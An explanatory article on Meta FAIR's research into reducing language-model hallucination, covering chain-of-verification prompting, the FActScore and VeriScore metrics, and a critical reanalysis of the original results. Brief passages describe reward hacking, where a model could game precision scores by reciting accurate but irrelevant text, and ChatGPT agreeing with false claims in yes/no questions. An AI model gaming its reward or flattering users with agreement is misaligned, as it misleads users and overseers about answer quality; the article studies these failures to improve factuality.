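# Self-verification prompting and factuality training at Meta FAIR

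## What counts as a factual error, and how is it measured?

Self-verification prompting makes a language model state fewer false facts by changing only its instructions, while factuality training does so by changing the model itself. Researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, have worked on both since 2023. They began with chain-of-verification, a prompting method in which a model drafts an answer, questions it and revises it, then moved to training methods that reward accurate answers.

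These methods are meant to remove hallucination, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) define in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* as "plausible yet incorrect factual information". Such errors are hard to catch because they are plausible. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot that wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had won the International League's Pitcher of the Year award, when according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week.

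The FAIR papers on prompting and training use "hallucination" to mean a plausible statement that is false, and they check answers against Wikipedia or the web. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, reserves the word for text that conflicts with the model's training data or with the prompt, and treats falsehood about the world as a separate problem, "factuality". For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and answer Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* would not count it as a hallucination. The distinction is sensible because the two faults have different remedies. A model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but that adds nothing to its knowledge. The distinction is also hard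 for outsiders to apply, since few people can search a model's training data.

False statements are easier to spot in answers to some kinds of questions than others. Dhuliawala and colleagues used three kinds, and the later papers mostly used the last.

- A list question asks for a set of names, such as politicians born in Boston. A database supplies the correct entries, typically about 600 of them, and the model offers a handful.
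- A short-answer question has a fixed reply of a few words. "Who invented the first printing press and in what year?" has the answer "Johannes Gutenberg, 1450".
- A long-form question calls for one or more paragraphs, as in "Tell me a bio of" some person. The answer makes dozens of separate claims and no answer key exists.

In all three the model works closed-book: it sees no documents and must rely on what it absorbed in training.

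### Where a model's facts come from

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model further on example answers written by people or other models until it replies in the same manner.

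Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and adjusts the model so that the better one becomes more likely relative to the other. Developers usually collect the pairs beforehand, so as the model changes, the answers can differ from what it would currently write. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model write new answers during training. A program scores them, and the scores guide the next update. Reinforcement learning conventionally follows pretraining, but *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a method that uses it during pretraining.

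Developers also rely mainly on online reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The training focused on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, and it seems to have made the models less accurate about facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of long-form questions. The share of correct claims was about 10 percentage points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for the Qwen team's QwQ-32B.

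Another approach is retrieval, in which a search engine or database fetches documents and the model reads them along with the question. This reduces factual errors considerably but doesn't eliminate them. The chatbot that promoted Eric Hacker could use a search engine, yet Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported only 71.5% of the claims in its biographies.

### FActScore: the share of claims that hold up

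That percentage is a FActScore. Min and colleagues devised the measure because a single verdict on a whole biography, or even on a sentence, is too coarse. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The method splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against Wikipedia. An answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its atomic facts that are supported. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answered, excluding refusals.

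People first did the checking by hand, at about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then automated it. One language model splits the text into individual facts, a retriever finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model uses those passages to judge whether each fact is true. The strictest variant adds a statistical test of how well the claim's wording fits the reference text, and counts a fact as supported only if it passes both checks.

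The estimator's reported error of less than 2% applies to a model's average score, in which wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, and it holds only if one picks the best variant for each model. The careful variant differed from the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for the chatbot with search. FAIR used this variant for both chain-of-verification and its first factuality training method, described in *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The models in those experiments answered without search, so the smaller errors are probably the better guide.

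A more basic defect of precision is that a model can raise it by saying less. A single correct sentence about a person's nationality scores 100%, while a detailed page with a few errors scores lower. Min and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a biography of Mary I of England. Its statements are accurate, so FActScore does not penalize it for failing to explain how Mary returned to the line of succession after her father's annulment had removed her from it.

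### VeriScore: adding a reward for detail

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, tried to repair this and to reach beyond biographies. Most long answers contain advice, comparisons and opinions along with facts, and a method that extracts everything ends up looking for evidence that betacyanin, a plant pigment, is like a superhero cape. VeriScore works in four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences as context, and writes out only the verifiable claims. Each describes one event or state and makes sense by itself, so "he" becomes a name.
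2. Each claim becomes a Google query, and the program collects up to ten results, with their titles and snippets.
3. A second model decides whether the results support the claim. Every part must have support. Claims that the results contradict and claims on which they are silent both count as unsupported.
4. The program combines precision with a measure of completeness, called recall.

Write T for the number of claims in an answer, S for the number supported, and K for the number of supported claims expected of a complete answer. Then:

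- precision P = S / T
- recall R = S / K, with a ceiling of 1
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, search results support 15, and a complete answer should have 30. Precision is 15/20 = 0.75 and recall is 15/30 = 0.5, so F1 is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The table lists this answer between a very short one and a very long one, again with K at 30.

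| Answer | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Worked example | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Very long | 60 | 36 | 24 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Precision ranks the three-claim answer first. F1 ranks it last, as intended, but also ranks the answer with 24 unsupported claims above the one with five. Song and colleagues concede that F1 favours longer outputs and that whether longer is better is debatable. A reader who wants to avoid errors may well prefer the middle row.

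VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, so K depends on which models are compared. For biographies, Song and colleagues had a K of 26. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), a FAIR paper on retrieval, had a K of 43 because the models were told to give as many specific details as possible. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), an independent attempt to reproduce several training methods, fixed K at 20. The answer in the worked example would score 0.65, 0.48 and 0.75 respectively, so F1 scores from different papers are barely comparable.

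Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and don't use it. They report precision alongside the number of supported claims, which they call the detail level. This seems better, since it lets readers see whether a model became more accurate or just more terse.

### Why a win rate stands beside the factual scores

Precision and detail don't measure whether an answer addresses the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues imagine a model that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article whatever anyone asks. It would score very well on both measures but be useless. When these scores are used as training targets, a model can learn such shortcuts, a problem known as reward hacking.

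The usual safeguard is a win rate. A strong language model, GPT-4o in the later FAIR papers, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model under test wins, so 50% means parity. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, which is often the same model before the researchers applied their method. Lin and colleagues instead used a conventionally trained version of the model.

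A win rate doesn't measure factual accuracy, because the judge has no search results and can accept a plausible falsehood. In tests by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, QwQ-32B won 68% of its comparisons with its non-reasoning counterpart because its answers were more detailed, even though its precision was lower (38.3% versus 51.4%). Researchers can use a win rate to check whether a factuality method has made answers worse in other ways, but not whether it has made them more accurate.

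### How much weight the scores can bear

The main worry about VeriScore is that some of the claims it counts as "unsupported" will be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Most claims that count against a model are therefore ones for which nobody found evidence in a few search snippets.

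In Amatya and colleagues' study, two authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. This suggests that VeriScore makes models look somewhat less accurate than they are.

In a smaller check at FAIR, Chen, Li and colleagues tested whether VeriScore still matched human judgement when a system used VeriScore's checking models while writing. They sampled answers from that system and from an ordinary retrieval system, and asked six people to label single sentences as factual or nonfactual. Of the 120 annotations, the researchers excluded 25 marked "unable to decide". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between VeriScore and the annotators was 0.61 for the ordinary system and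 0.65 for the system that used VeriScore's checking models.

Kappa values above 0.61 conventionally count as substantial agreement, and the authors conclude that the gains in VeriScore were real gains in factuality. I would be more cautious, because with 95 judgements across two systems, either kappa could be off by 0.1 or more.

The annotators also judged whole sentences, so the check does not cover VeriScore's claim extraction. Both systems had documents to draw on, unlike a model that answers from memory. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who later used VeriScore as a training target, had no human validation and list this as a limitation.

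Human annotators also often disagree. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the two annotators gave the same label to 78% of claims (kappa 0.50). Scientific text seems even harder to judge. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) found only modest agreement between automatic checkers and experts. Scores from VeriScore and an open-source version of FActScore had a correlation of only 0.22 on the same answers, probably because one used Google and the other used a set of survey papers.

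The choice of evidence also affects scores for biographies. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the precision of an untrained Llama model fell from 35% to 14%, and it swapped places with some of the trained models in the ranking. VeriScore also counts repeated claims, such as "was a community leader" and "was an community leader", which it scored as two supported claims about the same woman. Removing claims that were irrelevant to the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that wrote at length.

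A gain of two or three points on these measures is therefore weak evidence of real improvement. Noise is much less likely to explain a 20-point gain measured with the same evidence source and opponent, though padding with true but irrelevant claims could still account for part of it.

### The FAIR papers in order

FActScore, by researchers at three American research institutions and Meta, appeared in May 2023, with Wen-tau Yih and Luke Zettlemoyer among the co-authors. A team that included Jason Weston released chain-of-verification that September. FLAME, released in May 2024, brought factuality into SFT and DPO. Xilun Chen was one of its two lead contributors, and Yih and Barlas Oğuz were co-authors. The working-memory paper appeared later that year, led by Mingda Chen and co-authored by Yih and Zettlemoyer, among others.

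*HalluLens* appeared in April 2025 and came from a largely separate group. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* first appeared later in 2025, and its revised version is dated 27 July 2026. It brought together Xilun Chen, Oğuz and Yih, who had worked on FLAME, and Weston, who had worked on chain-of-verification. The work on reinforcement learning during pretraining dates from January 2026. Yih helped create FActScore and co-wrote three of the later papers on improving factuality. VeriScore, by contrast, came from outside Meta, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

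## How does chain-of-verification work?

Chain-of-verification (CoVe) relies on the fact that a language model that gets something wrong in a long answer will often get it right when asked about it directly.

### The four steps

1. The model drafts an answer as it normally would.
2. It reads the user's question together with the draft and writes verification questions that might expose mistakes.
3. It answers those questions.
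4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023 that had only been pretrained. Because it couldn't follow instructions reliably, they began each prompt with three worked examples and let the model continue the pattern. The examples for planning pair facts from a passage with questions about them, but the model can word its own questions freely. For instance, if a draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, the model might write "When did the Mexican American war start and end?"

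Newer models can plan verification questions from an instruction alone. The CoVe-style check in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) prompts the model for at most five questions, each about one specific point and answerable without seeing the solution. The last condition matters because a model given "Where was he born?" in a separate prompt, without the draft, can't tell who "he" is.

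Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the method with a request that ChatGPT got wrong, for politicians born in New York. The draft opens with three names:

| Name in the draft | Verification question | Answer | In the final list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | Where was Hillary Clinton born? | Chicago, Illinois | No |
| Donald Trump | Where was Donald Trump born? | Queens, New York City | Yes |
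| Michael Bloomberg | Where was Michael Bloomberg born? | Boston, Massachusetts | No |

The final list begins with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who presumably came from a part of the draft that the published example omits. The list no longer includes Clinton and Bloomberg, who were probably in the draft because both had political careers in New York.

On a list question, CoVe mainly removes wrong names, because its verification questions cover only names already in the draft. It has no step that looks for names the draft left out. In a biography it can also correct some errors, because the answer to a verification question may supply the right date to replace a wrong one.

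### What each variant hides

A language model's next word depends on everything in its prompt, so if the prompt includes the draft when the model answers a verification question, the model may copy the draft's mistake. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared four variants, which differ mainly in what the prompt contains during the third step.

| Variant | In view while the model answers a question | Hidden | Model calls for ten questions |
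|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and answers so far | Nothing written so far | 3 |
| Two-step | All the questions, the answers so far | The draft | 4 |
| Factored | One question | The draft, all other questions and answers | 13 |
| Factor+revise | One question | The draft, all other questions and answers | 23 |

In the joint variant, the model writes the verification questions and their answers in response to a single prompt, with each answer straight after its question. The two-step variant uses a separate prompt for the answers that omits the draft. The model still answers all the questions together, so a mistake in one answer can affect the next. Factored verification prevents this by giving each question its own prompt, which otherwise contains only some worked examples of questions and answers.

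Factor+revise answers the questions in the same way and then adds a separate comparison. For each question, another prompt gives the model the original claim and the new answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. In the last step, the model writes the final text from whatever was consistent. In the other variants, the model has to detect any conflict while rewriting.

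The paper's example of this comparison shows how it can go wrong. A draft mentions "the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas", the verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Both dates are correct, since Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and the United States annexed it in 1845, but Dhuliawala and colleagues say the model should detect an inconsistency. A question about the wrong event can lead the model to delete a true statement, even when it answers the question correctly.

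With n verification questions, the factored variant needs one model call for the draft, one for the plan, n for the answers and one for the final text, or n + 3 in all. Factor+revise adds n calls for comparisons, for a total of 2n + 3. The joint variant always needs three calls, and the two-step variant always needs four.

Biographies require more model calls. The worked examples and the draft together were too long to fit in a Llama 65B prompt, so Dhuliawala and colleagues split each biography into passages, typically sentences, for planning and for rewriting. If a draft of five sentences yields ten questions and each sentence has its own planning and rewriting prompts, the factored variant needs 21 calls instead of 13.

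The delay grows more slowly than the number of calls. The ten answers don't depend on one another, so a computer can produce them at the same time, and the user waits for only four rounds of generation (five with factor+revise). The calls that answer single questions are also short. Still, making 13 or 23 calls instead of one is expensive for a chatbot with many users.

### Why a model can catch its own error

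The main evidence comes from the list questions, for which the Wikidata database supplied the correct names. Only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B drafted were correct. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked the same model individual verification questions about those names, it answered about 70% correctly.

These percentages measure different things, so the model did not go from 17% to 70% accuracy at one task. As a rough calculation, if 17 of 100 drafted names are right and each check has a 70% chance of giving the right verdict, the model keeps about 12 of the 17 right names and 25 of the 83 wrong ones. About 32% of the remaining names are then right, which matches the precision the factored variant reached on these lists. The match is partly luck, because a wrong birthplace keeps a wrong name on the list only if it is the city in the question. But the calculation shows that fairly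 unreliable checks can nearly double precision when the draft is bad enough, though they also remove some correct names.

The short question is probably so much easier partly because of the direction in which a model has to recall the fact. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) draws on earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models find it easier to answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" than "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", though the same fact answers both. A list question gives a city and a profession and asks for names. Most writing about politicians starts with the name and then gives the birthplace, and the verification question follows the same order.

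Asking a model the same question again is not enough to correct its mistakes. When Dhuliawala and colleagues reworded their request for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT still wrongly named Clinton and Bloomberg, but it did better on short questions about individual people.

A second explanation is that the long answer itself causes some of the errors. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes/no questions that a model can't work out in a single step: whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a set of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a new session it correctly said that 13 is not a factor.

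Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. Once the model has written "no", it continues with text that fits, including false claims it would otherwise reject. In separate sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims in its own explanations, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Those rates probably overstate the models' ability somewhat, because the claims tested were all false, so a model that tends to answer "no" would score well, and the questions were designed to provoke a hasty answer. Even so, the false claims are hard to explain by a lack of knowledge, because the models could often reject them when asked separately.

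Yang and Jia found a similar result with questions modelled on CoVe's. FAIR had not released its Wikidata set, so they rebuilt it with questions such as "Name a writer who was born in Oran, Algeria." They selected wrong answers that the model contradicted when it answered verification questions, put each one back into the prompt as the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 26% of these answers, Olmo2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5 7B 11%. On questions about the children of celebrities' parents, the rates ranged from 1.5% to 15%. These small models rarely withdrew a wrong answer unprompted, even though their own answers to verification questions contradicted it. The figures don't measure how common such errors are, because Yang and Jia kept only errors that the models could in principle detect.

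To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model was treating a statement as true. Just after the model answered, the classifier's output was a good predictor of whether the model would withdraw the answer, but a poor predictor of whether the answer was correct. They also tried adding the word "is" after each answer, which forced the model to say something more about the person. Llama's withdrawal rate rose from 26% to 57% on the Wikidata questions, but there was no such gain on the celebrity questions. A verification question has a similar effect because it makes the model state the birthplace, so the conflict appears in the text.

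### Does hiding the draft matter?

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that a model tends to repeat its own false statements when they are in its context, and their factored variant did better than the joint one on every task. Later experiments have better isolated the effect of earlier errors, though mostly on arithmetic and puzzles.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on keeping a running total over many turns, with all the numbers supplied in the prompt. The researchers altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt, much as factored verification removes the draft, reduced the problem.

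Reasoning models did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. But in *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed solutions can hurt reasoning models too, which suggests that these models may also need factored verification. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to verify each, and then had them solve the problem from scratch. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% on ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. GPT-5 did much better, losing at most about six points on any of four competition sets when it saw one failed solution.

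The two results are compatible. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models had to read the failed solution to verify it. Thinking seems to help a model ignore old errors when it has no reason to consult them, but to help less when the model has to examine them, as when it checks its own draft under the joint variant.

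It is unclear how far this applies to facts. When Cheng and colleagues told the models outright that the failed solution was wrong, accuracy still dropped on most of the tests. The exception was a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. Errors in remembered facts may therefore be easier to correct than errors in reasoning.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tests a fresh prompt more directly, but its evidence is weak. Song planted 150 errors in code, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session did better than a second review in the session that had produced the text (F1 of 28.6% against 21.7%). It was not significantly better than a single review in the old session (27.1%), and the detection rates for factual errors were nearly equal, at 48% and 50%. Song had to exclude one run because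 its records could not be verified. Factored verification is also meant to get around a model's commitment to its own earlier errors, and the model had no such commitment to the planted ones.

Even factored verification brings the draft back at the end, because the model needs to see it to revise it. The prompt for this step shows the original passage alongside the verification answers, which it labels "From another source" even though the same model wrote them. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test this wording separately, but a later finding suggests it could help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to an error in their own output and to the same error from outside. On one set of school mathematics problems, models produced 179.5% more phrases that signal a correction when the error came from outside. The parallel is loose because the CoVe prompt presents the answers,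 not the draft, as coming from outside.

### Why open questions work better than yes/no questions

Hiding the draft from the model achieves little if the verification question repeats the draft's claim. When the draft wrongly lists New York as Michael Bloomberg's birthplace, asking "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" avoids showing the model the error again, as "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" would.

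Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three types of verification question on 55 lists taken from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films or endemic orchids of Vietnam. One type was a fixed template, "Does X answer the question", with each name from the model's draft answer in place of X. The model wrote the other two types itself, as either yes/no or open questions.

| Type of question | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
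|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did better than yes/no questions only with factored answering, probably because in the joint variant the draft's claim is in the model's context however the question is worded. The differences are small, though. The final lists held about two names each, so a gap of 0.03 comes to three or four names across the whole test.

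ChatGPT has agreed with false statements when asked yes/no questions about them. It correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked an open question about the birth date of Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister. But when asked whether he was born on 27 July, it said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, and in the next sentence placed his birth at a hospital in Washington, D.C. Training is one likely cause, since developers often train chatbots on human ratings, and people tend to prefer agreeable replies. Snowballing may also contribute, because "yes" is an easy first word and the rest of the answer has to follow from it.

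Some models lean towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five later models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. Most of the models also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, so the bias was towards the word itself rather than a position. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

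When CoVe uses yes/no verification questions, a model biased towards answering "yes" will leave false claims in the text, while a bias towards "no" will make it delete true ones. Open questions avoid both problems because they contain no proposed answer to accept or reject.

### What self-checking cannot fix

Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own abilities limit how much the method can improve its answers. If a model has learned the wrong birthplace for an obscure politician, it will probably give the same wrong city in the draft and in the check, and factor+revise will mark the claim as consistent because the two answers agree. Separate prompts keep the draft from influencing the check, but both answers still depend on the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a match between two independent sources.

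The authors also limit their claims to facts that an answer states directly, excluding faulty reasoning and opinions. They suggest using retrieval to answer the verification questions, but did not try it.

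## How much did chain-of-verification gain in its first tests?

In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues tested CoVe on four sets of questions, and answers became more accurate on all four. On one set that asked for lists of names, precision more than doubled, but most of the names in the final lists were still wrong.

### The tests

Every test compared Llama 65B's answers with and without CoVe. For the baseline, the prompt contained three worked examples of the task (few-shot prompting), and the model gave one answer. For CoVe, the same examples also included verification questions and revised answers. The model always chose the most probable next word fragment, so random sampling did not affect the results.

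- **Wikidata lists.** 56 questions of the form "Who are some [profession]s who were born in [city]?"
- **Wiki-Category lists.** 55 questions made by putting "Name some" in front of the title of a Wikipedia category. The researchers expected these to be harder because the topics vary so much.
- **MultiSpanQA.** 418 questions that each have several short answers. They come from a reading test, but the model had to answer without the passages. The researchers kept only factual questions with answers of up to three word fragments per item, so that the model had a reasonable chance.
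- **Biographies.** Requests for a person's biography, scored with the automatic version of FActScore.

| Test | Measure | Starting model | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | not run |
| Wiki-Category lists | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | not run |
| MultiSpanQA | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | not run | 0.48 | not run |
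| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | not run | 63.7 | 71.4 |

The paper's headline gains use the best variant for each test, which means three different variants across four tests. Picking the winner on the same questions that supply the score flatters the method a little. Only the joint and factored variants ran on everything. With factored verification throughout, Wikidata precision is 0.32 instead of 0.36, and the gain on biographies is 7.8 points instead of 15.5. (The paper describes the larger gain as 28%, which is relative to the starting score.)

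### Did the answers lose errors or gain facts?

On the Wikidata lists, CoVe improved precision by deleting names. With the two-step variant, the average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Across the 56 questions, that is a drop from about 165 wrong names to 38, and from about 33 right names to 21.

The checks clearly separated right names from wrong ones to some extent. CoVe cut the number of wrong names by 77% and right names by 36%, whereas deleting names at random would have left precision at about 0.17. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names "relatively small", which is fair compared with the drop in wrong names but generous for a loss of more than a third. The final lists averaged about one name each, and only 21 right names remained across the 56 questions, so at least 35 questions ended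 with no correct name.

The Wiki-Category results look kinder to the right names, which fell only from 0.55 to 0.52 per answer with factored verification, while wrong names fell from 4.05 to 1.52. But some of these counts must be wrong. For two rows of the preprint's table, dividing the right names by all names does not give the reported precision:

| Variant | Right names | Wrong names | Precision from these counts | Precision reported |
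|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The other rows all agree with their counts. The reported precision is probably more reliable than the counts here. If the two-step variant had reached a precision of 0.49, it would have been the best on this test by a wide margin, but the paper names the factored variant as the best. Both variants would need between 1.8 and 1.9 wrong names per answer to match the reported precision. The 0.52 in the two-step row may be a copying error, as the same number appears in the row below. The precision gain still holds, but we can't tell from the counts how many errors CoVe removed from these lists.

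For biographies, the paper gives the FActScore and the average number of facts, which can be multiplied to estimate how many facts were right and how many were wrong. This is only an estimate because FActScore averages the percentages of individual biographies instead of pooling their facts. A fact counts as wrong here if the automatic checker found no support for it in Wikipedia.

| System | FActScore | Facts per biography | Right, roughly | Wrong, roughly |
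|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| with CoVe, joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| with CoVe, factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| with CoVe, factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 41.3 | 64.9 | 26.8 | 38.1 |
| InstructGPT | 41.1 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.7 | 34.7 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| PerplexityAI (with search) | 61.6 | 40.8 | 25.1 | 15.7 |

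Factor+revise halved the number of wrong facts and lost about half a correct fact per biography, a much better trade-off than on the Wikidata lists. The joint and factored variants each lost 1.5 to 2 correct facts per biography, so the extra step in factor+revise, in which the model compares each claim with the new answer, seems to preserve true statements as well as catch false ones. This step also raised the score by 7.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for switching from joint to factored verification.

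MultiSpanQA is the only test on which CoVe clearly added correct information. With factored verification, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so the final answers included correct items that the first answers had missed. This is probably because the answer to a verification question can replace a wrong date or name on MultiSpanQA, whereas on a list question it can only show that a name should be removed.

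### Comparisons with other systems

With CoVe, Llama 65B went from scoring below ChatGPT and PerplexityAI on biographies to scoring above both. Dhuliawala and colleagues find the result against PerplexityAI particularly impressive because PerplexityAI could search the web. But the scores are weaker evidence than they look, mainly because the biographies differ so much in length.

ChatGPT's biographies had more than twice as many correct facts as CoVe's, but four times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on the reader, but a short biography is also easier to get right. Min and colleagues found that all three commercial systems became less accurate towards the end of a biography. They suggest that early facts, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. A biography that stops after 12 facts avoids much of this decline.

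To check whether shorter biographies would score higher without CoVe, the researchers cut Llama 2 Chat's biographies to ten sentences, which raised the score only from 41.3 to 42.7. But at ChatGPT's average of 4.4 facts per sentence, ten sentences would still contain 44 facts, compared with 12 in CoVe's biographies. The relevant test would have been a cut to three sentences.

CoVe's lead over PerplexityAI is also doubtful. PerplexityAI's 61.6 is an automatic estimate, and human raters gave it 71.5, about the same as CoVe's 71.4. The automatic checker underrated only PerplexityAI, the system with search, by this much, so CoVe and PerplexityAI are probably tied. However, ChatGPT declined to answer 14% of the requests and PerplexityAI 9%. Min and colleagues presume that both benefited because FActScore leaves refusals out.

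The average also combines different results for well-known and obscure subjects. CoVe improved on the starting model for both. It beat PerplexityAI on more frequent facts but lost to it on very rare ones. This is to be expected, since a search engine can find a page about an obscure person. Even with search, though, PerplexityAI's precision fell by half between the best-known and least-known people.

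Llama 2 70B Chat, a newer model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, did worse than the Llama 65B baseline on every task. Its precision was 0.12 on the Wikidata lists and 0.05 on the Wiki-Category lists, and its F1 on MultiSpanQA was 0.20. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered all three scores and left its score on the biographies about the same. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that general instruction tuning produces more hallucinations or incorrect outputs.

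Llama 65B and Llama 2 Chat did not get the same prompts, so that conclusion goes too far. Llama 65B's prompt included three example answers. Llama 2 Chat's included none, and the model tended to add unrequested material, even though the researchers told it to list only the answers and used another program to pick out the names. On MultiSpanQA, it found slightly more of the correct answers than Llama 65B did (recall of 0.40 against 0.38), but its precision was 0.13. These scores suggest that it had about as much knowledge as Llama 65B but wrote far more. The researchers did not try CoVe on Llama 2 Chat, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method helps a model of that kind.

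### How firm are the gains?

The paper reports no error bars or significance tests, and two of its question sets are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that even the usual error bars would have been too narrow at this size, because they rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes large samples. In simulated tests with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For percentages, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula that is more accurate in small samples.

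For the Wikidata counts, that formula gives a range of 12% to 23% for the starting model's precision and 25% to 48% for the two-step variant's, with no overlap. For the Wiki-Category lists, the ranges are roughly 8% to 16% and 16% to 30%, which just touch. These ranges are still somewhat too narrow because the formula treats every name as an independent trial, while a model that knows little about politicians from a given city will probably get several of them wrong together. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why precision doubled on one set and nearly doubled on the other.

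The first tests don't show clearly which variant is best. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step and factored variants both kept 21 right names, and they differed only in how many wrong names they kept (38 for two-step, 44 for factored). The joint variant kept 23 right names and 55 wrong ones, which is also too close to the others to separate them with any confidence. Better evidence for hiding the draft is that factored verification beat joint verification on all four tests, which would happen by luck about one time in 16 if the two were equally good. That result is only suggestive, and the later experiments on errors left in a model's context are stronger evidence.

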